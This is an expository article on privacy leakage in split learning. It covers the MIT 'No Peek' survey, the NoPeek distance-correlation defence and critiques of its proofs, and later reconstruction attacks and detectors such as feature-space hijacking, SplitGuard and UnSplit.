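# Ramesh Raskar and Colleagues on Privacy Leakage in Split Learning: the "No Peek" Survey, NoPeek and Later Attacks

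## The 2018 survey and the meaning of "no peek"

Split learning trains one neural network in two places. The client, which holds the private data, runs the network's first layers, and a server runs the rest. The client keeps the data and sends the server the output of its last layer for each input. These outputs are called activations, or "smashed data" in many papers. Ramesh Raskar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced the method in 2018, and much of the later argument about it is over how much of the data a server can work out from the activations.

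The group had hospitals in mind. A small hospital or remote screening centre collects too few diagnostic images to train a good network. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, measured the effect of having less data by dividing CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs, evenly among ten parties. A network trained on one party's share classified 72.5% of test images correctly, compared with 92.5% for a network trained on all ten shares. Pooling records would close such a gap, but hospitals often can't do this. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, attribute this to mistrust between institutions, patients' limited consent, and regulations such as HIPAA, the US law on health records.

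Raskar leads the Camera Culture group at the MIT Media Lab and wrote the first split learning paper with Otkrist Gupta. Praneeth Vepakomma, a graduate student in the group, was first author of the December 2018 survey, and Tristan Swedish, Raskar, Gupta and Abhimanyu Dubey were co-authors.

### One training step

Suppose the network has been cut after some layer, the cut layer. Write $f_c$ for the client's part and $f_s$ for the server's. For a batch of inputs $x$ with correct answers (labels) $y$, one step of the basic version goes like this:

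1. The client computes the activations $z = f_c(x)$ and sends $z$ and $y$ to the server.
2. The server computes the prediction $\hat{y} = f_s(z)$ and a loss $L$, a number that measures how far $\hat{y}$ is from $y$.
3. The server works backwards through its layers, calculates how the loss would change with each of its weights (the network's adjustable numbers), and updates them. It stops at the cut with the gradient $\partial L / \partial z$, which tells how the loss would change with each activation.
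4. The server sends that gradient to the client, which carries the calculation on through its own layers and updates its own weights.

Applying $f_c$ and then $f_s$ is the same as applying the whole network, and the chain rule allows the backward pass to be split at the same point, so Gupta and Raskar could argue that split training gives the same result as ordinary training. Their experiments supported this. Split training reached 92.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 92.45% on a single machine, and both methods reached 57.1% on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

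When there are several clients, they take turns training. Each one fetches the current client-side weights from the client that trained last, either directly or as an encrypted file, and continues training from them. All the clients therefore end up with the same first layers, and any one of them could give those layers to the server.

In the basic version, the server also gets the labels, which in a hospital may be diagnoses. In the U-shaped version, the server returns its output to the client, which runs the last few layers, computes the loss and starts the backward pass. The inputs and labels stay with the client, but the client still sends the server the activations at the first cut.

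### What a server could try

A passive server follows these steps but tries to learn the data from what it receives; the security literature calls it "honest-but-curious" or "semi-honest". An active server breaks the protocol by sending back manipulated gradients, which push the client's layers towards producing activations that are easy to read. *LightSplit* (2026), a paper on defences, treats the passive server as the main practical threat, on the ground that clients can detect the manipulation. It also notes that split learning is hard to defend against either kind of server because the server sees the activations for each example rather than a sum over many.

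A reconstruction attack is an attempt to recover the private input from its activations. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, write the general form as

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x^*} \; \mathcal{L}_{rec}(f_c(x^*), z) + \lambda R(x^*)$$

The attacker looks for a candidate input $x^*$ whose activations match the observed $z$. The term $R$ penalises candidates that don't look like real data, such as images full of speckle, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The formula contains $f_c$, so the attacker needs the client's layers or a reasonable approximation of them. The 2018 case for split learning relied heavily on the server not having those layers.

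### The survey and its rule

In *No Peek*, Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) coined the term "no peek" for "distributed deep learning techniques that do not share their data in raw form". A method meets this definition if the server never handles the original records, no matter how much it could infer from the data it does handle.

Keeping raw data from the server is easily confused with not revealing the data. The group's project page, MIT Media Lab's *Split Learning*, asks whether a server can train a model "without accessing raw data from clients", which is the no peek rule. The press coverage it lists includes a Technology Review story whose headline is a much stronger claim: "A new AI method can train on medical records without revealing patient data".

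The survey also lists more things to protect than the no peek rule covers: the input features, the labels, the details of the model (architecture, weights and loss function), and identifying information such as which party contributed a given record. The rule covers only the input features, and only by requiring that they not be sent in raw form. Basic split learning gives the server the labels. A server that deals with clients one at a time can also link each batch to its client. Gupta and Raskar suggested routing activations through intermediate parties, as the anonymity network Tor does with web traffic, but left this to future work.

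The survey compares three methods that satisfy the rule. In federated learning, every client downloads the whole model, trains it on its own data and returns the changes to its weights, which the server averages into a new model. Large-batch synchronous SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure) is similar, but each client returns a gradient after a single batch, and the server updates the model as soon as the fastest clients have returned theirs. The third method is split learning, called SplitNN in the survey. The table below shows what each method reveals, according to the survey, along with the survey's resource figures, which come from Gupta and Raskar's experiments. Computation is in teraflops (here, trillions of arithmetic operations) per client, for a VGG network on CIFAR-10. Traffic is in gigabytes per client, for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version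 of the dataset.

| | Raw data | Architecture and weights | Intermediate values | Computation, 100 clients | Traffic, 100 clients | Traffic, 500 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-batch SGD | not revealed | revealed | revealed | 29.4 | 13 | 14 |
| Federated learning | not revealed | revealed | revealed | 29.4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| SplitNN | not revealed | not revealed | revealed | 0.1548 | 6 | 1.2 |

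SplitNN cuts the client's computation by a factor of about 190, because the client runs only a few layers. With 100 clients, it needs twice as much bandwidth as federated learning, but with 500 clients it needs half as much as federated learning. This is probably because a split learning client sends activations for every example it holds, so when five times as many clients share the same data, each sends a fifth as much (6 GB becomes 1.2 GB). A federated client sends the whole model however few examples it has. Vepakomma and colleagues acknowledge this, though elsewhere they rate SplitNN's bandwidth as "low" and federated learning's as "medium".

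On privacy, they write that SplitNN outperforms the other two methods "on all these aspects", but their table shows an advantage only in the middle column, architecture and weights. None of the three methods reveals raw data, and all of them reveal intermediate values. Another table in the survey arranges methods by "decreasing levels of leakage", with SplitNN at the bottom, but the authors didn't measure leakage for any of them.

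Even the middle column is less reliable than it looks, because the server in Gupta and Raskar's original protocol knows the client's architecture and lacks only the weights. The server sends the first client a description of the layers to run, and its control over the architecture is one of the protocol's stated requirements.

### Why activations were supposed to be safe

The survey gives three reasons for thinking that a server can't get from activations back to data.

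One argument for privacy is that deep layers produce compact representations, which keep what the task needs and drop the rest. The survey supports this with a single citation, to work by Swedish and Raskar on following a path, where the representation was enough for navigation without revealing image features. This may well be right for a deep cut, but the savings in the table come from a shallow one. VGG's first layer expands the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image to 65,536. A client can get a more compact representation by keeping more layers, which the survey mentions as a way to save bandwidth, but the client then has to do more of the computing, so the efficiency and privacy arguments depend on cuts at different depths.

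The next reason is that ReLU, the function that many networks apply after each layer, has no proper inverse. It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so a zero in the output could have come from any negative number. But this protects the input less than it seems to. After one layer, each positive output gives anyone who knows the weights one linear equation in the pixels. If half of VGG's 65,536 first-layer outputs are positive, there are about ten equations for every unknown. Deeper layers are harder to invert, but an attacker only needs an input close to the original, and knowing what chest X-rays generally look like rules out most of the alternatives that ReLU leaves open.

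That leaves the hidden weights, on which most of the argument depends. Gupta and Raskar had accepted that a server could build a decoder, a network that turns activations back into inputs, but thought it would need the client's current weights to do so. They argued that the server couldn't find those weights if the client's part included a fully connected layer, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. The $N$ units of such a layer can be arranged in $N!$ different orders without changing what the network computes. For 4,096 units, trying the orders one by one at one per second would take longer than the present age of the universe.

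This shows little more than that guessing the weights by brute force is hopeless. The paper calls the $N!$ arrangements "functionally equivalent", so a server doesn't need to know which one the client uses. It needs only some mapping from activations to plausible inputs, which it could try to learn from examples. The argument also requires the client to have a fully connected layer, but VGG and ResNet have theirs at the end, so a client that runs only the first few layers has none. Gupta and Raskar called the argument a sketch and said a rigorous analysis was beyond the paper's scope. In later attacks, as Shabbir and colleagues describe, a server can train its own imitation of the client's layers without knowing their weights or structure.

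The survey points to this kind of danger in federated learning, the rival method. It cites a 2017 attack by Briland Hitaj, Giuseppe Ateniese and Fernando Perez-Cruz that approximately reconstructed data in collaborative training, and suggests that federated learning is exposed because its clients and server share the model. Ateniese later co-wrote *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020), which reversed the ranking, concluding that both methods are vulnerable but split learning "consistently leaks more information". The ranking is still disputed. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023), a comparison on five health datasets, found a lower risk of inversion with split learning.

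### Methods with guarantees

The survey also covers three general techniques that come with mathematical guarantees. The authors concede that the guarantees of one of them, differential privacy, are "currently theoretically backed unlike in SplitNN or Federated Learning".

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a procedure puts out. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

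$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether a given person's record was in the data. The survey describes a method that Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016 for training networks with this guarantee. At each step, the method shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed size, adds random noise to the total, and then updates the weights. More privacy requires more noise, which reduces accuracy, and each training step uses up part of a limited privacy budget.

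Vepakomma and colleagues recommend combining differential privacy with split learning but don't work out how. Abadi's method adds noise to the gradients, but the server receives the activations before any gradients are computed, so the client would have to add noise to the activations as well. The survey's remark that differential privacy breaks the no peek rule once the budget runs out also seems confused, since exhausting the budget weakens the guarantee but doesn't give the server anyone's raw records.

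Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compute on encrypted data "without ever decrypting it", as Lauter puts it in *Private AI*. Such schemes can handle additions and multiplications, which make up most of a neural network, but functions like ReLU need a polynomial approximation. The "No Peek" survey credits the technique with a higher level of security and no trade-off between hiding the data and accuracy, but objects to the computing resources it requires. Logistic regression, a far simpler model than a deep network, needed 10 GB of memory for 1 MB of data, and researchers had tested encrypted networks only on small problems such as recognising handwritten digits.

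Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its input secret. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. The "No Peek" survey says that the technique had seen little use with deep learning and that practical versions would have to wait for specialised hardware.

In 2018, the methods with privacy proofs required too many resources or reduced accuracy too much, while split learning required fewer resources but had no proof. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), which Raskar and Vepakomma co-wrote with many others, warns that the values communicated in split learning can, in general, reveal information about the underlying data. It mentions NoPeek, a modification of the training procedure by Raskar's group, as a way to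 reduce that leakage, and calls formal privacy guarantees for split learning "still an open problem".

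## How NoPeek reduces leakage from activations, 2019 to 2020

In ordinary split learning, the client's layers are trained only to help the server predict the labels, and the loss doesn't penalize activations that resemble the input. NoPeek adds such a penalty. *Reducing Leakage in Distributed Deep Learning for Sensitive Health Data* (Vepakomma, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method at a workshop in May under the name NoPeekNN. *NoPeek* (Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, 2020) extended it and tested it against a simulated attacker. Raskar is the last author of both papers and one of four researchers behind the US patent on the method, which the MIT Technology Licensing Office's *Reducing Leakage in Distributed Deep Learning for Sensitive Health Data* lists as granted.

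### The loss

For a batch of inputs $X$ with activations $Z$, labels $Y$ and predictions $\hat{Y}$, NoPeek minimises

$$L = \alpha_1\,\mathrm{DCOR}(X, Z) + \alpha_2\,\mathrm{CCE}(Y, \hat{Y})$$

CCE is categorical cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It averages $-\log p$ over the batch, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct class. DCOR is distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence that ranges from 0 to 1 and also detects non-linear relations. The 2019 version minimises its logarithm. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the trade-off between the two, and $\alpha_1 = 0$ gives ordinary split learning.

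Only the client can compute the first term, because it needs the raw data. The server computes the second term in the basic version of split learning, and the client does in the U-shaped one. Writing $\theta_c$ for the client's weights, the client combines the two gradients at the cut:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_c} = \left(\alpha_1 \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{DCOR}}{\partial Z} + \alpha_2 \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CCE}}{\partial Z}\right)\frac{\partial Z}{\partial \theta_c}$$

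The server still sends the CCE gradient, and its own layers train on CCE alone, so a client can adopt NoPeek without any change to the server.

In MIT Media Lab slides from 2019, Vepakomma set out two ideal goals for $Z$. It should contain everything in $X$ that helps predict $Y$, and it should be statistically independent of $X$. No useful classifier can meet both goals exactly. The client computes $Z$ from $X$ without randomness, so $Z$ can be independent of $X$ only if it is the same for every input, in which case it can't help predict $Y$. In the slides, both goals are only approximate, and the weights determine which takes priority.

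In 2020, Vepakomma and colleagues argued for distance correlation over other measures of dependence because it has a closed formula, works with gradient descent and has no settings to tune, whereas mutual information has to be estimated by a separate optimisation. Distance correlation was still in use in 2025, when *How Breakable Is Privacy* proposed a defence for networks divided between two parties that includes it as one term in the loss.

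### Distance correlation on four numbers

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov defined distance correlation in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2007). It compares distances, and is high when inputs that are far apart tend to have activations that are far apart. Suppose four inputs are the numbers $x = (1, 2, 3, 4)$ and their activations are $z = (2, 4, 1, 3)$.

1. Compute the distance between every pair of inputs, $a_{kl} = |x_k - x_l|$, and between every pair of activations, $b_{kl} = |z_k - z_l|$. For instance, $a_{12} = 1$ and $b_{12} = 2$.
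2. Double-centre each table: from every entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. Every row and column now sums to zero. The results are

$$A = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} -7 & -1 & 3 & 5 \\ -1 & -3 & 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 & -3 & -1 \\ 5 & 3 & -1 & -7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} -3 & 3 & -1 & 1 \\ 3 & -7 & 5 & -1 \\ -1 & 5 & -7 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 & 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

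3. Multiply matching entries and average the 16 products. This gives the squared distance covariance, $5/16$.
4. Do the same for $A$ with itself and for $B$ with itself. Both give $13/16$.
5. Divide the result of step 3 by the square root of the product of the two results in step 4, which gives $5/13$, and take the square root. The distance correlation is $\sqrt{5/13}$, or about 0.62.

Let $z$ be the remainder when $2x$ is divided by 5. The ordinary correlation between $x$ and $z$ is exactly 0, so distance correlation detects a relation that ordinary correlation misses. But anyone who knows the rule can recover $x$ from $z$ without error, because $x$ is the remainder when $3z$ is divided by 5.

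Distance correlation tends to be high in small samples. Of the 24 ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 4, this one and its mirror image have the lowest value, 0.62, and all 24 are reversible. As a list gets longer, the distance correlation between it and a random shuffle of it approaches 0, but a lookup table can still recover every number, so a low score doesn't rule out inversion.

There is still some reason to expect the penalty to help. If the true distance correlation is exactly zero, $X$ and $Z$ are independent, and no attacker can learn anything about $X$ from $Z$. The first few layers of an image network also tend to map similar inputs to similar activations, so they are unlikely to learn features by accident that have low distance correlation but can still be decoded. However, *Unleashing the Tiger* shows that a network can be deliberately trained to produce such features.

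A network can also lower the score without scrambling anything. Székely and colleagues prove that the sample value reaches 1 only when one set of points is a shifted, rescaled, rotated or mirrored copy of the other. Rotating the pixel values could make a picture unrecognisable, but the score would rightly still be 1 because the rotation is trivial to undo. Stretching a single feature is just as easy to undo but lowers the score. If one of 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance is multiplied by a huge number, the distance correlation between the original and stretched data falls to about 0.3, even though dividing that feature by the same number restores the data exactly.

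The group's papers also use two versions of the measure. The code in the 2020 paper uses plain distances, as in the steps above. The theory in both papers builds on *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction via Distance Correlation Maximization* (Vepakomma, Tonde and Elgammal, 2016), which squares the distances. Squaring makes the algebra easier, but a score of zero no longer guarantees independence. For single numbers, the squared version is the absolute value of ordinary correlation, so the example above would score 0.

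### The 2019 experiments

Vepakomma and colleagues trained networks with and without the penalty on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and on a set of colorectal tissue images. The distance correlation between inputs and activations was lower with the penalty.

| | Without NoPeek | First few epochs with NoPeek | End of training with NoPeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.95 | below 0.34 | about 0.19 |
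| Colorectal histology | 0.92 | below 0.46 | 0.33 |

On the tissue images, validation accuracy was about 0.69 both with and without NoPeek. Training took longer with NoPeek because networks with a larger $\alpha_1$ needed more epochs (passes through the data) to reach high accuracy. Each extra epoch also sends the server another set of activations for the same patients, computed with slightly different weights, so a server that keeps them all has more data from which to reconstruct the images.

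These figures show that gradient descent can lower the distance correlation in the loss, but they don't show whether anyone can recover the images. The authors wrote that the low early values meant no leakage during training, but a distance correlation of 0.34 or 0.46 doesn't establish that.

Their one reconstruction test used an autoencoder, a network whose first half compresses an image and whose second half, the decoder, rebuilds it. They applied the penalty to the layer between the halves. With $\alpha_1$ at 0.9, the network could not rebuild MNIST digits, while the same design without the protected layer rebuilt them reasonably well. But the decoder was part of the penalized network. An attacker would instead train a decoder on the activations of a classifier, which must retain enough about the image to identify its class.

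### The argument from KL divergence

The 2019 paper also has a theoretical argument that lowering distance covariance (the unnormalised quantity from step 3) makes the data harder to recover. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}(P\|Q)$, which measures how poorly one probability distribution, $Q$, approximates another, $P$, and is zero when they are identical. Vepakomma and colleagues take it as their measure of invertibility and argue in three steps:

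1. Distance covariance equals $n^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\mathrm{Cov}(X)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z))$, where $n$ is the number of examples and the trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
2. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, this trace is at least $\det(\mathrm{Cov}_{ZX})\det(\mathrm{Cov}_{XZ})$. The cross-covariance matrix $\mathrm{Cov}_{XZ}$ records how each input feature varies with each activation.
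3. The determinant of the cross-covariance is the cross-entropy $H(X,Z)$, and $D_{KL}(X\|Z) = H(X,Z) - H(X)$. Minimising distance covariance therefore minimises the product $D_{KL}(X\|Z)\,D_{KL}(Z\|X)$.

None of these steps holds. The objections here come from checking the algebra, not from a published critique.

With squared distances, distance covariance is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of $\mathrm{Cov}_{XZ}$. The trace in the first step instead contains only the covariance of the inputs among themselves and of the activations among themselves, so shuffling the activations among patients would not change it.

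The inequality in the second step is missing a root. For a $d \times d$ cross-covariance matrix, the correct lower bound is $d\,|\det(\mathrm{Cov}_{XZ})|^{2/d}$. Without the root, the inequality can fail. For example, if $Z = X$ and $X$ has two uncorrelated features, each with variance 10, the trace is 200 but the product of determinants is 10,000. The determinant is also defined only if the activations have as many dimensions as the input.

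The third step seems to borrow from the formula for the entropy of a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, which is $\frac{1}{2}\log\det(2\pi e\Sigma)$. But that formula takes the logarithm of the determinant, and $\Sigma$ is the distribution's own covariance, not a cross-covariance. Cross-covariance measures only how paired values of $x$ and $z$ vary together, while cross-entropy compares the two distributions and ignores the pairing. If $Z$ were an independent draw from the same distribution as $X$, the cross-covariance would be zero, but the cross-entropy would equal the entropy of $X$, which could be almost anything.

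A small KL divergence between $X$ and $Z$ has no bearing on whether $X$ can be recovered, so even a correct proof of the conclusion wouldn't help. In the four-number example, $x$ and $z$ each take the values 1 to 4 once, so the divergence is zero in both directions, yet recovery is perfect. The divergence is also zero if $z$ is a random draw from the same four numbers, which makes recovery impossible. Activations that copy the input have zero divergence too.

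A second argument in the paper is about the difference between the two divergences. Vepakomma's slides present this argument as a "proof of one-way property". In it, the quantity to be minimised also includes the terms $\|X - Z\|$ and $\|Z\|$. The first term is smallest when the activations equal the raw data, which is the opposite of what NoPeek is meant to achieve.

The relevant KL divergence is between the joint distribution of $X$ and $Z$ and the distribution they would have if they were independent. This is their mutual information, and a low enough value limits what any attacker can recover. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) lists formal guarantees against reconstruction based on differential privacy, conditional mutual information or Fisher information (a measure of how sensitively an output responds to its input). Each guarantee bounds an attacker's chance of success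 or expected error, given stated assumptions about what the attacker knows. The 2019 argument provides no such bound for NoPeek.

### The 2020 attacker and the burn-in

The 2020 paper drops the KL argument and relies on experiments. Vepakomma and colleagues assume that an attacker, at the server or at another client, has obtained some of the raw training records along with their activations. The attacker trains a decoder on these leaked pairs and applies it to the activations of all the other records. They justify this assumption by citing data breaches, but any client in split learning can produce such pairs more easily by running its own data through the shared first layers.

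They call the setting "relatively worst-case". The data it provides favors the attacker, but they exclude several other attacks, including malicious training by an active server, membership inference (finding out whether a given record was in the training set) and model inversion. Model inversion often means recovering typical training examples from a finished model, but later work, including *How Breakable Is Privacy*, also uses the term for reconstructing inputs from activations, which NoPeek is meant to prevent.

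The 2020 version also deals with the start of training, when the penalty has not yet taken effect and the activations reveal the most. Before sending anything, the client runs a burn-in on its own device to find representations $Z$ that maximise the squared distance correlation with the labels minus the squared distance correlation with the raw data. This adapts the method of Vepakomma and colleagues from 2016, which maximised the sum of the two because it was meant to summarise data rather than hide it. On CIFAR-10 and on a table of Boston house prices, dependence on the raw data fell while dependence on the labels persisted. The authors report that the burn-in was crucial for preventing reconstruction in the first epochs.

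The method has two weaknesses. Its formula uses squared distances, so it may leave non-linear dependence in place. It also adjusts the representations directly rather than a network's weights, and the paper gives little detail on how the client's layers come to produce those representations. *NoPeek-Infer* (Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, 2021) later addressed the case where all training takes place on the client's premises.

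### The reconstruction tests

To simulate the attacker, Vepakomma and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, one with NoPeek and one without. They ran the validation images through each network, then used 90% of the resulting pairs of images and activations (9,000 pairs for CIFAR-10) to train a decoder and the other 10% to test it. The decoder learned to minimise the distance between the original and reconstructed pixels.

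The authors acknowledge that a better decoder or loss may exist, and say they only wanted a fair comparison with regular training. The results therefore show how much NoPeek hinders the decoder they used, and a stronger one could recover more from the same activations.

The evidence for CIFAR-10 is a set of sample pictures. The decoder produced nothing recognisable from the NoPeek activations, but its reconstructions from the ordinary network were also imperfect. The authors attribute those imperfections to the activations coming from the last layer, although they write that the network was cut in the middle.

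The test on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, is more informative. The network predicted age, race and gender, and most faces reconstructed from its NoPeek activations were unidentifiable and tended towards the average face in the dataset. A decoder trained to minimise pixel error produces such faces when it can't recover the details, because the average gives the lowest expected error. The result could therefore reflect missing information in the activations or a weak decoder. The authors also found that pixel error rose with NoPeek, but they warn that this measure ignores the meaningful features of an image.

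NoPeek reached an accuracy of 0.82 on this dataset. Adding uniform noise to the activations also blocked reconstruction but reduced accuracy to chance. This is a weak comparison because almost any method would beat noise that strong. A useful comparison would test how well a smaller amount of noise protects the faces when accuracy is also 0.82.

In the medical test, a network predicted the severity of diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. Other researchers had shown that such images can reveal gender and smoking habits. The decoder lost blood vessels and dark spots with both networks, and more of them with NoPeek. But the authors had already shrunk the images to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes much of that detail, and they note that diagnosis also needs the detail. They don't report how accurately the NoPeek network graded the disease.

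NoPeek can also hide a single attribute. To hide race, for example, the client minimises the distance correlation between the activations and race while the network learns to predict age and gender. The authors found that faces became hard to reconstruct even when the client ran only one convolutional layer. They judged the method by the reconstructed faces, but training a classifier to predict race from the activations would test more directly whether race was hidden.

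In a comparison of accuracy and leakage, NoPeek lowered distance correlation from 0.6 to 0.22, while accuracy fell much less. The starting value is well below the 0.92 and 0.95 of the 2019 experiments. Ordinary training also reduces distance correlation beyond a certain layer, and the authors describe NoPeek as a regulariser that increases this reduction. The possible reduction depends on where the network is split, because a fully connected layer reaches low values more easily than a convolutional one, which largely preserves the layout of the image.

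## Reconstruction attacks during training, 2020 to 2026

The simulated attacker in the 2020 NoPeek paper had access to leaked pairs of images and activations but didn't interfere with training. In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Dario Pasquini, Giuseppe Ateniese and Massimo Bernaschi studied a server that has no leaked pairs but can send the client manipulated gradients. The client can't easily check that a gradient comes from the agreed task, so the server can train the client's layers to produce activations that the server can already decode.

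### Feature-space hijacking

For this attack, the server needs auxiliary data, meaning examples of the same kind as the client's. If the client holds face photographs, other people's faces will do, and they don't need labels. The server doesn't need to know the client's architecture, its weights or even the task. It trains three networks of its own:

1. A pilot encoder turns auxiliary images into features with the same shape as the client's activations.
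2. A decoder turns those features back into images. The server trains it together with the pilot, so the pilot's features are decodable from the start.
3. A discriminator $D$ learns to tell the pilot's features from the client's activations, giving a high probability to the pilot's.

In place of the real gradient, the server sends the client the gradient of

$$L_{hijack} = \log(1 - D(f_c(X)))$$

This loss falls as the discriminator misclassifies the client's activations as the pilot's features. Once the two are hard to tell apart, the server applies its decoder to the activations. In the experiments, the decoder recovered the right images. The loss didn't guarantee this, because it compares only the two sets of features, which could overlap even if individual images were mapped to the wrong places.

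The attack reconstructed MNIST digits accurately within about 1,000 training steps, and faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, within about 3,000. Moving the cut deeper slowed the attack but barely changed the final error. The attack worked even when the auxiliary data was a fairly poor match for the private data. With CelebA as its auxiliary data, the server recovered infants' faces from UTKFace, although CelebA contains no infants. For skin lesions, 900 auxiliary images were enough to attack a separate collection of 10,015.

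Hiding the labels from the server doesn't help either. In U-shaped split learning, the server can ignore the gradient that the client's last layers return and train a separate network to feed those layers plausible values, so the client sees its loss fall as expected.

### NoPeek against an active server

During a hijack, NoPeek's penalty competes with the server's loss. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on MNIST with penalty weights $\alpha_1$ from 100 to 10,000. A weight of 100 had no effect on the attack, and only very high weights stopped it. They argue that such weights would also stop the client from learning an honest task, because the penalty would swamp any gradient from the server. They offer this as an intuition and did not measure the loss of accuracy. It is plausible, since the 2019 autoencoder test used a weight of only 0.9.

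The server can also outweigh the penalty by scaling up its own loss. Multiplying the loss by 25 overcame the penalty even at the highest weights tested. This shifts the balance between the two terms as much as dividing $\alpha_1$ by 25 would, so a weight of 10,000 acts like 400. The client could cap the size of the gradients it accepts, but this would also weaken the training signal from an honest server.

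The most damaging result for NoPeek is that a decoder can reconstruct images from features that have low distance correlation with them. The researchers trained an encoder and a decoder together on CelebA, with a loss that added the distance correlation between images and features to 50 times the reconstruction error. The distance correlation fell as low as in a network trained only to reduce it, yet the decoder could still reconstruct the faces. This demonstrates the weakness from the four-number example in a real network. A server could use such an encoder as its pilot, and the client's penalty would then no longer oppose the attack. However, one party controlled both networks in the experiment, so it doesn't show how easily a server could force such features on a client.

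The 2020 NoPeek paper excluded malicious training from its threat model, so none of this contradicts its claims. Pasquini and colleagues wrote that the approach "seems to offer reasonable security in the case of a passive adversary".

### Detecting manipulated gradients

Pasquini and colleagues thought that clients would struggle to notice a hijack, because they never have the whole network to test. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) gives clients a way to detect one. The hijacking loss doesn't depend on the labels, so a client can send some batches with random labels and see whether the returned gradients change. An honest server's gradients should change a lot, because the random labels push the client's layers away from the task they were learning.

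The client sorts the gradients into a set $F$ from the fake batches and a set $R$ from the regular ones, and splits $R$ at random into $R_1$ and $R_2$. It then computes

$$S = \frac{\theta(F,R)\,d(F,R) - \theta(R_1,R_2)\,d(R_1,R_2)}{d(F,R) + d(R_1,R_2) + \varepsilon}$$

$\theta$ is the angle between the summed gradients of two sets, $d$ is the difference between their average gradient sizes, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $S$ should be high when the server is honest. It stays low under a hijacker because fake and regular gradients then differ no more than two random halves of the regular ones do. The client rescales $S$ to lie between 0 and 1 and treats scores below 0.9 as suspicious. It discards the updates from fake batches, which made up a tenth of all batches in the tests, and accuracy didn't noticeably fall.

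SplitGuard detected every hijack within the first epoch in 100 runs on each of four image datasets, but false alarms are a difficulty. The table compares a fast rule, which uses the latest score, with a voting rule, which averages scores in groups of five and takes the majority result. It gives detection times as fractions of the first epoch.

| | Fast: false alarms | Fast: detection | Voting: false alarms | Voting: detection |
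|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 12% | 11% | 65% |

Under the fast rule, the attacker recovered little more than noise, but on CIFAR-100 the client would have accused nine out of ten honest servers. The voting rule is more usable but gives the attacker more time. On MNIST it takes about 500 batches, roughly half the number the attacker needs to recover accurate digits. On the two CIFAR datasets, the images recovered by that point lacked the distinguishing features of the originals.

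Erdoğan and colleagues also tried a server that mixed the hijacking loss with the real one, and SplitGuard still detected it every time. A server might try to evade detection by identifying the fake batches and answering them honestly. In the basic version of split learning the server sees the labels, so it could train an honest classifier on the side and use it to flag batches whose labels are nearly all wrong. The client could make fake batches less obvious by randomising fewer labels, but this would weaken the test. Shabbir and colleagues list two other detectors, SplitOut, which uses outlier detection, and a "gradients scrutinizer", which checks intrinsic attributes of the gradients.

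### Passive servers: UnSplit and PCAT

Detectors of this kind can't catch a passive server. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) assumes such a server, which knows the client's architecture but has no auxiliary data. The server starts with a randomly initialised copy of the client's layers and a guess at the input. It adjusts them in turn until the copy's output matches the observed activations, with a penalty on speckled images.

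UnSplit includes an early test of NoPeek against a passive server, with three layers on the client. The table gives the reconstruction error as mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between original and reconstructed pixels.

| | MSE without NoPeek | MSE, $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ | MSE, $\alpha_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.065 | 0.083 | 0.078 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.177 | 0.181 | 0.181 |

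NoPeek made little difference on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST the reconstruction error rose, but the higher NoPeek weight gave less protection than the lower one, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. Each figure is an average over only 50 images, and the undefended networks were trained for 20 epochs while the defended ones were trained for 10. Erdoğan and colleagues judged that the recovered images were still high quality and concluded that NoPeek hadn't reduced leakage enough.

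MSE is a poor measure of reconstruction quality on these datasets because so much of each image is black. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an entirely black image would have an MSE of about 0.11 on MNIST, not far above the attack's 0.08. The evidence against NoPeek here therefore depends on the sample pictures. The authors also tested NoPeek against two older attacks. It greatly weakened the one in which the attacker has neither the client's weights nor any way to query its layers, but not the one in which the attacker has the weights.

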